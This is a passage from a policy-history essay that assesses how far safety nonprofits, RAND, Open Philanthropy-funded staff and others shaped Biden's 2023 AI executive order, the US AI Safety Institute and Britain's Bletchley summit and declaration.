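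| 10. Government use | Rules for agencies' own AI, faster hiring | Supporters of the Blueprint, officials short of technical staff |
| 11. Work abroad | Talks with other countries on standards | Diplomats and allied governments |

Most of the order therefore deals with subjects that the safety nonprofits, narrowly defined, did not work on. The groups that worked on those subjects had good access to the White House. On 12 July Vice President Harris met the heads of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the National Fair Housing Alliance and AARP, which represents older Americans, among others. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* records that officials and guests agreed that more safeguards should follow from the Blueprint. Prabhakar and the president's domestic policy adviser also attended, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, which was one of the guests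 (CDT 2023).

Counting requirements may understate how much safety mattered to the officials, since a requirement that companies report on their models counts the same as a requirement to hold a meeting. Deadlines are another sign of priority. About 90% of the requirements in the safety section had a fixed deadline, compared with 64% in the civil rights section and 50% in the sections on workers and privacy. Stanford HAI notes that under earlier orders, agencies carried out tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them, or at least more visibly. Officials seem to have treated safety as urgent, but much of the section concerns hacking and weapons, which security agencies would have worried about without nonprofits.

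Buchanan stressed such dangers. According to the summary of Geopolitics Decanted's *All Things AI*, a podcast recorded at the White House, he explained why "Terminator AIs" were not coming to kill people, but "evil people using AI just might". That puts his concerns closer to a security official's than to those of the extinction statement's signatories, although many safety nonprofits also worked on AI-assisted biological weapons.

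Officials disagree slightly about why the order was so long. Prabhakar told Levy that they had "deliberately" covered many kinds of risk because different people would face them at different times. Reed, who believes it was the longest executive order in American history, told Sidecar that it was so long partly because enthusiastic Cabinet members each wanted their department included. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), described the order as an attempt to "paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions".

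These explanations can all be true. Adding a section to an executive order is easy, so the White House could give something to unions, civil rights groups, companies and people worried about catastrophe without choosing between them. This makes it more plausible that safety nonprofits got something into the text, but less plausible that the order depended on them. If those nonprofits had not existed, officials would still have had seven other subjects to write about, and allies asking them to address most of those subjects.

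### The US AI Safety Institute

On 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute would develop standards for testing AI models and give researchers places to study new risks. According to Stanford HAI's tracker, Raimondo named the institute's leaders on 7 February 2024, and the next day she named a consortium of outside organisations to work with it.

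The order directed NIST to write guidelines for testing models, create benchmarks and help provide places to run the tests. It did not mention an institute, although Prabhakar told Hendrix in June 2024 that it had "instructed NIST to start an AI safety institute". The Commerce Department chose to set one up to do this work and announced the decision on the first day of the Bletchley summit, when Britain was creating an institute of its own. Anyone who helped write the testing clauses can therefore claim credit for the work the institute was given, but not for the decision to create it.

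The institute outlasted the order. The second Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and companies were still submitting their leading models to it for voluntary tests in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

### Whether and when there would have been an order

If only the safety nonprofits, narrowly defined, had been absent, nearly everything that pushed officials to act would have remained. ChatGPT would have come out on the same day, and Prabhakar could have given the same demonstration. Biden and Reed would still have regretted the government's slowness on social media. Unions and civil rights groups would still have wanted the Blueprint turned into something stronger. These causes seem to have been enough without the nonprofits, so the order would very probably have existed in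 some form.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the nonprofits in the broad sense, because Buchanan might not have been in the White House. He told ChinaTalk that technical knowledge is unusually valuable in policymaking, whether an official has it or a think tank supplies it. CSET had helped to provide both officials with that knowledge and advice from outside government. Without such people, the work might have gone more slowly, but the senior officials who drove it had come to their jobs by other routes and had the president's support.

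ChatGPT probably had a much larger effect on the timing. Buchanan's group had to argue inside the government for more than a year to get the chip controls, at a time when few people cared about AI. The order was far broader, but it took about seven months from the demonstration to the signature. Biden told Zients that they could not "move at a normal government pace". Reed says that a few officials had worried about AI in advance, but "most of us didn't see it coming". Without ChatGPT, the administration might have produced only a narrower order, and might have taken longer to do it.

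Safety nonprofits may have shortened those seven months somewhat. The pause letter and the Center for Humane Technology's presentation both came in March, when officials were deciding how much attention to give AI, and Reed's account of his meeting makes some effect plausible. Nobody has produced a memo or a change of schedule showing how large it was. Officials also had their own reasons to hurry. Stanford HAI suggests that they set such short deadlines partly because a new president might revoke the order. They may also have wanted it signed in time for the Bletchley summit, which Harris was about to attend.

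## RAND, funded staff and the order's reporting rules

The White House wanted rules for advanced AI models quickly, and RAND had some of the few people in Washington who could write them. In mid-December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter, which summarises the article, adds that these staff included Jeff Alstott, RAND's senior information scientist, and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting rules.

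RAND accepts that it helped with the order. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged the assistance a few days before the signing, and a spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. In another statement, quoted in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (2025), RAND said that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order and that its researchers supplied technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request. These statements are more modest than Politico's account, but they don't contradict it. RAND's recommendations could have included draft clauses, and Matheny's staff could have written them without him. Outsiders would need the drafts to check how much of RAND's wording survived.

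Few claims of influence over the policies of 2023 are this well supported, since RAND and its critics agree on the main fact. But if officials asked for the drafts, as RAND says, they had already decided to act on advanced models, and RAND could affect only what they did. RAND also runs four research centres for the federal government, so writing at an agency's request is fairly ordinary work for it.

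Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Bordelon about the story. Bordelon did not find it unusual that officials had moved from the White House to a think tank that still worked closely with it. He said the bigger issue was the staff's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and worries a great deal about catastrophic AI risk.

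### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz made a stronger claim than Politico had, writing that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had given a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. His only support is a footnote in which he invites the reader to compare the two documents. The table compares Alstott's testimony in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) with the text of Section 4 in the Federal Register.

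| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report the location and power of clusters above 10^20 operations a second; Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Reporting adopted, customer checks weakened, security absent |
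| Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold tell the government how they protect their models | Weakened |
| Independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their own red-team tests | Weakened; power to hold a release absent |
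| Companies and agencies can share safety problems in a "safe harbor" | Nothing comparable | Absent |
| Companies that make DNA to order, or sell machines for making it, check their customers | A voluntary framework covers customer checks; federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow it | Weakened |
| Suppliers screen orders above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening but sets no length | Weakened |

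Five of Alstott's six subjects appear in the order, but only the reporting of large clusters appears in roughly the form he proposed, and the order set a higher threshold of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach that threshold only if each chip averaged 10^16 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, manages about a tenth of that in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, and less than half by Nvidia's highest figure. A company could therefore have owned well over 10,000 of the best chips without having to report them.

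For models, the order used Alstott's number but imposed a different duty. He wanted developers to maintain good security, whereas the order required them to describe whatever security they had, so a company with poor security could have complied by reporting it.

The order kept the least of the proposal for independent assessment. Alstott compared that proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. It called for a risk assessment before training, tests at regular intervals and a safety review before release. The order instead required companies to report the results of their own tests to the government. It also instructed the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological and other threats, but it gave nobody the power to stop a release.

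Calling the gene-synthesis clauses a "weakened" version of Alstott's proposal overstates the difference. Suppliers could ignore the framework, but many had a commercial reason to comply because they would otherwise lose customers whose research depended on federal grants. The order also included details missing from Alstott's testimony, such as having the Department of Homeland Security stress-test the screening systems.

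The safe harbour is the only recommendation not reflected in the order. Alstott wanted companies to be able to report safety problems without worrying about getting into trouble. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo written after the order, warned that companies might still withhold such problems for fear of liability and that no single body was coordinating the reports.

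Cruz therefore overstated the match. His letter also presents Section 4 as a plan to control speech, although most of the section concerns weapons, hacking and the security of models and infrastructure. It wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, when Moskovitz and Tuna finance it. The letter is less useful as an analysis of the order than for what it relays from Politico and for its questions to RAND, which include a request for the names of everyone there who had advised the government on the order.

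The weaker wording doesn't necessarily mean that officials rejected Alstott's advice. He was speaking to senators, who can pass laws, while the White House had to rely on existing ones. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that even the reporting rules went too far under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the government could obtain goods for the Korean War. Presidents have since used the act for oil pipelines, ventilators and, more controversially, baby formula. Mehra accepts that it allows the president to collect information but thinks Biden's disclosure rules had too little to do with producing or stockpiling anything. If Mehra is right, the White House adopted as much of Alstott's list as the law allowed, and possibly more.

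The order also contains provisions that Alstott did not mention to the senators. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that could evade human control through "deception or obfuscation". Companies also had to report tests for self-replication, an idea that came to the government from the Alignment Research Center through OpenAI. Both provisions are closer to the safety nonprofits' main worry than anything on Alstott's list, which is mostly about theft, weapons and disease. Either RAND's drafts went further than his testimony or officials also took ideas from elsewhere.

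### Why the testimony resembles the order

Alstott testified 41 days before Biden signed the order. Much of the text probably existed by then, since the White House had announced in July that it was developing an order, and officials are very unlikely to have got their ideas from the hearing. If Alstott had already sent them drafts, he was probably telling the senators what he had told the White House earlier. He may even have known what officials planned to include, in which case the order influenced the testimony. The resemblance between the testimony and the order therefore adds little to Politico's report about the drafts.

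Some of the dates are consistent with RAND having influenced the order. Alstott's testimony built on earlier testimony by Matheny, and Alstott had been promoting rules for advanced AI since the spring. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal on 19 April to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations established by the founder of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email and explained that the document was not yet final.

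Alstott sent that email two weeks before the chief executives' meeting at the White House, and two months before the first reports that officials were preparing a set of actions on AI. The email would be strong evidence of influence if the proposal contained the order's reporting rules and thresholds. But Politico described the proposal only as a plan for licensing, which the order did not adopt, and did not say whether it included a threshold such as 10^26.

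Alstott's career could also explain the match. Before joining RAND, he worked on technology and national security at the White House science office and the National Security Council. Matheny oversaw that work and had hired Buchanan, who shared his interest in advanced AI. Bordelon told Schreckinger that Matheny and Alstott had gone straight from the White House to RAND.

When a former official's proposals resemble an order his old colleagues wrote, he may have persuaded them, or they may have all reached the same view while they worked together. In the second case, RAND saved the White House some work, but the order would have said much the same thing without RAND's help.

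Some of the clauses also have older sources. The rules on cloud customers extend Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Biden made the connection in a message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. The earlier order concerned foreign hackers who rented American computers, which may be why the customer checks apply only to foreigners. Biden's order also directed officials to build on existing government guidance on gene synthesis. A nonprofit that recommended either measure in 2023 was therefore supporting a direction the government had already taken.

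A later order is also some evidence that such rules don't depend on RAND. In 2026 Trump signed an AI order with some tasks similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's officials were not fond of effective altruism, yet they also wanted the government to examine advanced models early. The comparison is only suggestive, because they relied on voluntary oversight and could take ideas from Biden's order.

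### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations is the only number that Alstott's testimony and the order have in common. It is less distinctive than it looks, which makes it weaker evidence of authorship.

Alstott told the senators that a model of this size would be several times larger than any made before. The threshold therefore exempted every existing model and would probably cover the next generation, roughly as the July commitments had. Anyone who wanted that result and a round number had little choice but 10^26. If the largest existing model was only several times smaller, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered it, while 10^27 might have covered nothing for years.

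The number had also appeared in print in July, when the proposal by 24 researchers from nonprofits and labs used it as an example of a possible threshold. White House officials could have taken it from that proposal, from RAND or from one of the companies, or worked it out themselves.

This weakens RAND's claim to the number more than it weakens the claim of safety nonprofits in general, because the July proposal came from the same fairly small circle of nonprofits, think tanks and labs that Alstott belonged to. An official who had never listened to any of them might have defined advanced models by their capabilities, or left the definition to the Commerce Department. The circle probably deserves some credit for the use of a compute threshold, even if nobody can say which member suggested the figure.

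Other numbers in the order would be better clues to whether RAND wrote it, such as the 10^23 threshold for biological models. The order also counted machines as one cluster only if a network faster than 100 gigabits a second connected them. Alstott's testimony contains neither figure. If a RAND draft from the summer of 2023 contained both, that would be very strong evidence that RAND wrote that part of the order.

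Even without such a draft, RAND very probably changed some of Section 4's wording, because people who ask for substantial drafts usually use at least part of them. It is harder to judge whether the reporting rules would have existed without RAND. The companies had already promised in July to test their models and share information about the risks, so requiring them to report the results was an obvious next step.

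### What Open Philanthropy's grants paid for

Crediting RAND's work to safety nonprofits in the narrow sense requires showing that Open Philanthropy's money made a difference to it. The amounts below come from Politico's October article and from Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023).

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its launch in 2019 | $55 million | Founding the centre |
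| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Continuing support |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | The first group of fellows |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Several projects, including policy training and a centre for research on China |

Gifts to RAND in 2023 totaled $26 million. Cruz's figure of $16 million seems to combine the April and October gifts and leave out the one for biosecurity. Biden signed the order in October, so that month's gift is unlikely to have paid for any of the drafting.

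The April gift came in the same month as Alstott's licensing proposal. That was too late for the money to have shaped his views on AI or led him to write a detailed plan and show it to 40 staffers. He had also worked on AI and biosecurity for the government before joining RAND. Open Philanthropy was almost certainly funding someone who already agreed with it.

Grants can still matter without changing anyone's mind. Matheny could spend the AI and biosecurity grants however he liked, and they let him hire people to work on subjects he thought important. An employee with time to write a careful draft is more useful to a busy official than an equally knowledgeable one who has to work on something else. RAND might have paid for that time without the grants, since the government funds much of its research, but the work would have had to compete with everything else its sponsors wanted.

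RAND says its funders cannot influence its findings, and Bordelon's account to Schreckinger is compatible with that. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted people to study. He thought that directing so much money at one problem made it difficult for think-tank staff who doubted the danger to say so publicly. If he is right, the foundation shifted attention towards catastrophic risk without dictating anyone's conclusions. Such an effect is very hard to measure because it consists partly of reports that other people did not write.

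Bordelon obtained a recording of a meeting at which some employees complained about RAND's work on AI. Some feared that the organization was being used to put effective altruism's ideas into policy. Their complaints deserve some weight because they had more to lose than an outside critic. But they may not have known what Alstott's team had sent to the White House, and employees can resent a well-funded new department for ordinary reasons.

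Open Philanthropy has remained one of RAND's supporters. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists it and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, among the sources of gifts for an initiative within the Technology and Security Policy Center. These gifts don't show what effect Open Philanthropy's relationship with RAND had in 2023.

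### Horizon's fellows

The claim that Open Philanthropy had staffed the government is based largely on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical training in government offices and think tanks. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work for Congress or federal agencies.

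A funder can get someone into a job that would otherwise have gone to another person or stayed empty, or it can support someone who already shares its views and would have been hired anyway. Critics often count both as infiltration, but only the first changes who advises the government. The second may still give that person more time or better training.

Horizon probably brought people into government who would not otherwise have worked there. Congressional offices seldom turn down an expert whose salary someone else pays, and both critics and supporters interviewed by Politico said Washington was short of staff who understood technology. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for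 two congressional committees and for the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

It is less clear that Horizon chose people for their opinions. Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not require a particular worldview. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. That may well be true, but a fellowship known for AI and biosecurity would attract people worried about those subjects even without screening.

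Matheny, who sat on Horizon's board, had long believed in this kind of influence. Fox News quotes a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum in which he called government jobs "low-hanging fruit" and said that people in fairly junior positions could have incredible influence. He also recommended working from outside, as a contractor or at a think tank. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since done everything he called for. The speech is good evidence of what Matheny hoped to achieve, but the official gave no example of a policy that changed as a result.

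Politico did not have one either. It established that fellows attended the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September, and it found an Open Philanthropy web page saying that fellows would help to draft legislation. When it asked the offices what their fellows did, the answers were mostly unrevealing:

| Office | What it told Politico |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal | The senator makes his own decisions; no answer on whether the fellow worked on his licensing plan |
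| Heinrich | The fellow works under senior staff, and the senator decides policy |
| Young | The fellow works on biosecurity and has little to do with AI policy |
| Rounds | No response |
| House Science Committee | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act and later joined the permanent staff |

Nobody has connected a Horizon fellow to a particular clause in Executive Order 14110, though offices have good reason to minimise what a fellow does, especially one paid by someone else. Lazzaro wrote that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy", which was more than Politico's evidence could support. The fellows in Congress could at most have influenced bills, and Congress passed no law on advanced models that year. Those at the three departments had a better opportunity because the order gave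 their departments work to do, but their employment there is not evidence that they changed policy.

After hearing Alstott and other witnesses in September, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His remark is one of the more vivid signs that anyone from RAND had affected a politician, but it did not lead to a law.

### Buchanan's secondment from CSET

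Buchanan is a stronger case, because he worked in the White House and advised the president on AI while officials were writing the order. Matheny, who had joined the Biden administration in March 2021, recruited him under the same 1970 law that Horizon uses, according to details from government documents that the Washington Examiner published in April 2026. Buchanan had been directing the project on cybersecurity and AI at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

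Buchanan's financial arrangement was different from Horizon's. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. The documents therefore show that a presidential adviser came from a centre Open Philanthropy had financed, but not that a donor paid for his work in government.

CSET probably helped Buchanan get the job. Its founding director, Matheny, was choosing the staff and picked a senior colleague. Without the centre, Matheny might have known Buchanan less well or not at all. But Buchanan was also a professor with the kind of expertise the law was meant to bring into government. Another official looking for someone who understood both AI and cybersecurity could easily have picked him.

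Matheny left the White House in June 2022, and Buchanan became special adviser on AI a year later. By then, senior officials had seen him work on the chip controls and did not need a recommendation from CSET. CSET therefore explains his arrival in 2021 better than it explains his influence in 2023.

The Washington Examiner also pointed out that Anthropic later supported those chip controls and that Moskovitz had invested in the company in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan entered the government. Cruz had argued in 2024 that officials on such secondments might be serving their organisations' funders. This argument is weak for the chip controls because Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration supporting them in 2025, more than two years after they took effect. A company's approval of a policy does not show that officials designed it to benefit the company, and Buchanan had his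 own reasons for wanting to limit China's access to advanced chips.

The newspaper conceded that Buchanan's connection with CSET did not mean the centre or its donors had dictated his opinions. It noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, though some people think this still gives the preferences of the wealthy more weight in policy debates. Open Philanthropy could benefit from having somebody in the White House who thought computing power mattered, even if it had not persuaded him of this.

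Buchanan replied that he answered only to Biden and senior staff, had taken leave from his professorship, and had followed every legal and ethical rule. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to recruit AI experts. This reasonably answers the charge that he was working for someone else, but it doesn't settle whether another adviser would have wanted the same order. Someone less interested in computing power might have left the technical thresholds entirely to the Commerce Department. The documents concern Buchanan's hiring and pay and do not identify a clause he wrote.

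## How Britain came to hold the Bletchley summit

On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter appeared, the British government said in a white paper that it would be "premature" to regulate foundation models. Ten weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a world summit on the dangers of the most advanced models. The summit would have no legal force, so he did not need anyone to supply thresholds or reporting rules. It is harder to explain why he changed course and why he chose safety as the subject.

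### From the white paper to the announcement

The white paper continued a policy that Britain had followed for several years. Existing regulators would deal with how people used AI, and the government would not regulate the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) gives the fullest history of this policy. It comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the nonprofit whose researcher Markus Anderljung led the July 2023 proposal for regulating the most capable models, so it is not neutral about what followed. Officials must have finished most of the white paper before the pause letter came out, so the timing doesn't show that they had considered the letter and rejected it.

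On 17 April the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a parliamentary debate on data protection, arguing that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. But the government's next step that month was largely about growth. It put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to develop Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage people to adopt the technology, as well as make the country a leader in AI safety.

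Matt Clifford helped design the taskforce that spring, according to TIME. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups, and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. He was one of the first outside advisers known to have worked on Sunak's AI policy, and came from business, not from a safety nonprofit.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. In a joint statement, included in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they mentioned risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" and described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion. The government had therefore put both existential risk and Britain's ambition to lead in an official document six days before the Center for AI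 Safety published the extinction statement.

According to Ritchie and colleagues, who rely on a 2024 Politico article, the three executives also argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a London summit on the ethics of AI in 2018, and in April 2023 the twelve members of the European Parliament who answered the pause letter had asked for a world summit.

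TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a more dramatic account of the meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. They said Sunak surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, invited them to the summit, and got each of them to promise the government early access to new models. But the extinction statement was not yet public when they met on 24 May. Organisers collect names before they publish, so the executives may have already signed it and told Sunak. Or the two people, speaking more than a year later, may have confused the meeting with events of the following week.

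Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions the experts' warning from the week before but doesn't name the Center for AI Safety. It gives more space to Sunak's talks with other leaders and the three labs, and to Britain's advantages as a host. The release gives no venue and no date more exact than "this autumn", so officials could have put the plan together in a week. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak also hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but the summit created neither.

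On 18 June the government made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce, reporting directly to Sunak. Hogarth was a technology investor who had signed the pause letter and written a Financial Times essay about slowing the race to "God-like" AI. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government's announcement, lists safety research as a key focus of the taskforce's work before the summit. His appointment is the clearest sign that worry about catastrophe had changed British policy, because a government interested only in growth could have chosen many other investors. However, it came eleven days after the summit was announced, so it is better evidence about what Sunak wanted the summit to discuss than about why he called it.

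None of these accounts describes a meeting between Sunak and a safety nonprofit before 7 June. The people known to have spoken to him about the risks were the heads of three companies. The nonprofits could have reached him through the newspapers, those executives or his staff, but only the first route left much evidence.

### Sunak's own interest and his political motives

Sunak probably needed less persuading than most leaders. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, calls him the "driving force" behind the summit. He had studied business at Stanford University, in Silicon Valley, and had worked with and invested in technology companies during 14 years in finance. He told Elliott in *Rishi Sunak On AI* (2026) that a prime minister can push only a handful of personal priorities through the government and that AI should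 be one of three. He has an interest in being remembered as a leader who made AI a priority, since he now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and Elliott suggests that Sunak's work on AI has given him "something of a legacy".

Observers at the time suspected Sunak of several motives, including wanting a legacy. Gill (2023) pointed out in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that Sunak might have less than a year left in office and that the summit could be a welcome distraction from problems at home. But he thought people should also take Sunak at his word, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

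Brexit gave Sunak another reason to act. The June press release claims that leaving the EU allowed Britain to move faster on AI. *Sunak announces first AI summit, pitching UK role from US*, an Agence France-Presse report published by eNCA, described his "often uphill battle" to show that the country still mattered. Sunak also wanted investment. According to the release, OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices the month before, and the software company Palantir would base its European AI work in Britain. Shortly before the summit, Clifford wrote that Britain's leadership on safety was already attracting talent and money from the top AI companies.

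These motives don't fully explain why Sunak chose safety as the aspect of AI on which he wanted to lead the world. He could have invited the same executives to a conference about investment, or taken up the Tony Blair Institute's plan for British leadership in AI, which called for ten times as much new computing capacity as the government intended to build.

Britain may have held the summit because safety was a subject on which it could realistically lead. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain did not expect to match the United States or China at building models, and the EU was already writing the most ambitious law. Testing models for dangerous abilities was much cheaper than building them, and no other government was doing much of it. Sunak could have worked this out without reading any open letters. But his plan depended on researchers who already knew what to test for, and in 2023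 most of them worked at the labs or at safety nonprofits.

Some commentators suspected that Sunak was thinking about his next job, and *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023) mentioned the theory that he might go to Silicon Valley if he lost the next election. He became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025, though he said he would give the money to charity. ACOBA found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the role. According to its letter, he never met the company alone as prime minister, and Anthropic approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition.

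### The charge against effective altruists

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke argued in a Politico Europe article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, that people tied to effective altruism were shaping the British plans. The AI Now Institute later cited the article when it argued that fears about existential risk had often overshadowed the harms that AI companies were already causing.

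The Citizens, a campaign group that also drew on Clarke's article, made a similar charge just before the summit. It went through the people involved one by one and blamed the summit's agenda on a combination of effective altruism and large technology companies.

| Person | Part in the British work | Ties to which The Citizens objected |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Taskforce member | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; founded the Alignment Research Center, which effective altruist donors fund; once advised Open Philanthropy |
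| David Krueger | Taskforce member | More than $2 million from Open Philanthropy and similar funders |
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce member | His research institute received $10 million from Google |
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's joint representative for the summit | Two founders of DeepMind invested in his company |

The ties are real, but only Christiano's and Krueger's are to effective altruism. The complaints about Bengio and Clifford concern money from technology companies or their founders, and The Citizens offers no evidence that Clifford or Hogarth was an effective altruist. It also doesn't identify a decision that any of the four changed. Its list leaves out Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI and led Britain's approach to it, including the summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had previously been an adviser at the education department and a board member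 at the Cabinet Office.

Sunak had already announced the summit when Christiano, Krueger and Bengio joined the taskforce, which they did after Hogarth took charge of it. Their work there therefore cannot explain why the summit happened, though they could still have influenced what it discussed.

Hogarth recruited partly through a public appeal on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers. Someone unconnected with the taskforce copied it to an effective altruist website, in *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, and noted with approval that Hogarth seemed to take existential risk seriously. A government that wanted to test whether models could escape human control would have hired some people with links to effective altruism even if it had never heard of the movement, since many of the qualified candidates had received money from Open Philanthropy simply because they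 worked in this field.

That is a fair defence of the appointments, but it doesn't fully answer The Citizens, which asked why the taskforce had not chosen experts with a different outlook. The published safeguards dealt with financial conflicts. For example, the government required Hogarth to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. Such rules can't prevent advisers from sharing the same worries, and advisers who have spent years studying one danger will tend to put it on the agenda.

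### Whose words the declaration uses

The declaration's strongest word, "catastrophic", came from Britain. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on 19 October that Sunak wanted other countries to describe AI as capable of causing "catastrophic harm", and the declaration kept the word two weeks later.

The table compares the declaration with the open letters and with what the labs and the British government had been saying.

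| Subject | The open letters | The labs and the British government | The declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of most concern | Those more powerful than GPT-4 | "Frontier" models | "Frontier" models, at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones |
| Worst outcome | Extinction | "Existential threats" in May, "catastrophic harm" in October | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Loss of control | Among the pause letter's main fears | One of the dangers the taskforce was preparing to test for | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
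| Remedy | A pause, a regulator and liability for harm | Testing and voluntary safety measures | Testing, openness from developers and joint research |

The match is close in describing the danger but poor on the remedy, though the declaration leaves out "extinction", the word that had made the Center for AI Safety's statement famous. Its use of "alignment" is more telling. Safety researchers at the labs and nonprofits used the term constantly in 2023, but diplomats hardly ever did, so whoever drafted that sentence had almost certainly been reading or talking to those researchers.

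"Frontier" is harder to trace. The British press release of 7 June referred to "frontier systems" and "frontier AI labs" before the word appeared in the July proposal by Anderljung and others or in the name of the Frontier Model Forum, so the government did not get it from either. It probably picked the word up from the same circle of labs and nonprofits, whose members were already using it.

The term had advantages for nearly everyone in that circle. Nonprofits wanted governments to concentrate on the most dangerous models, and a narrow category spared most businesses from regulation. Ritchie and colleagues record objections that it would centralise power and direct attention to speculative risks. The focus on future models may also have suited the labs, though they had more to lose than any other companies if governments regulated frontier models.

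The declaration also asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, a term from the title of the government's own March white paper. Sunak had kept his earlier policy when he added a summit on catastrophic risks. A week before the summit, he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

Much of the rest of the declaration covers subjects that had little to do with the open letters, including human rights, bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries. Other governments had been pressing for a broader declaration. On the day it came out, Kamala Harris said in London that the world had to address "the full spectrum" of AI risks, not only existential ones, according to Quartz. Her speech came too late to change the text, but American diplomats had presumably made the same argument during the negotiations. Nobody outside the talks can tell which country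 asked for which sentence without seeing the successive drafts.

### Inviting China

China's presence made the declaration more impressive and probably vaguer. Some Conservative politicians opposed the invitation. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, though they weren't sure Beijing would accept. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the text.

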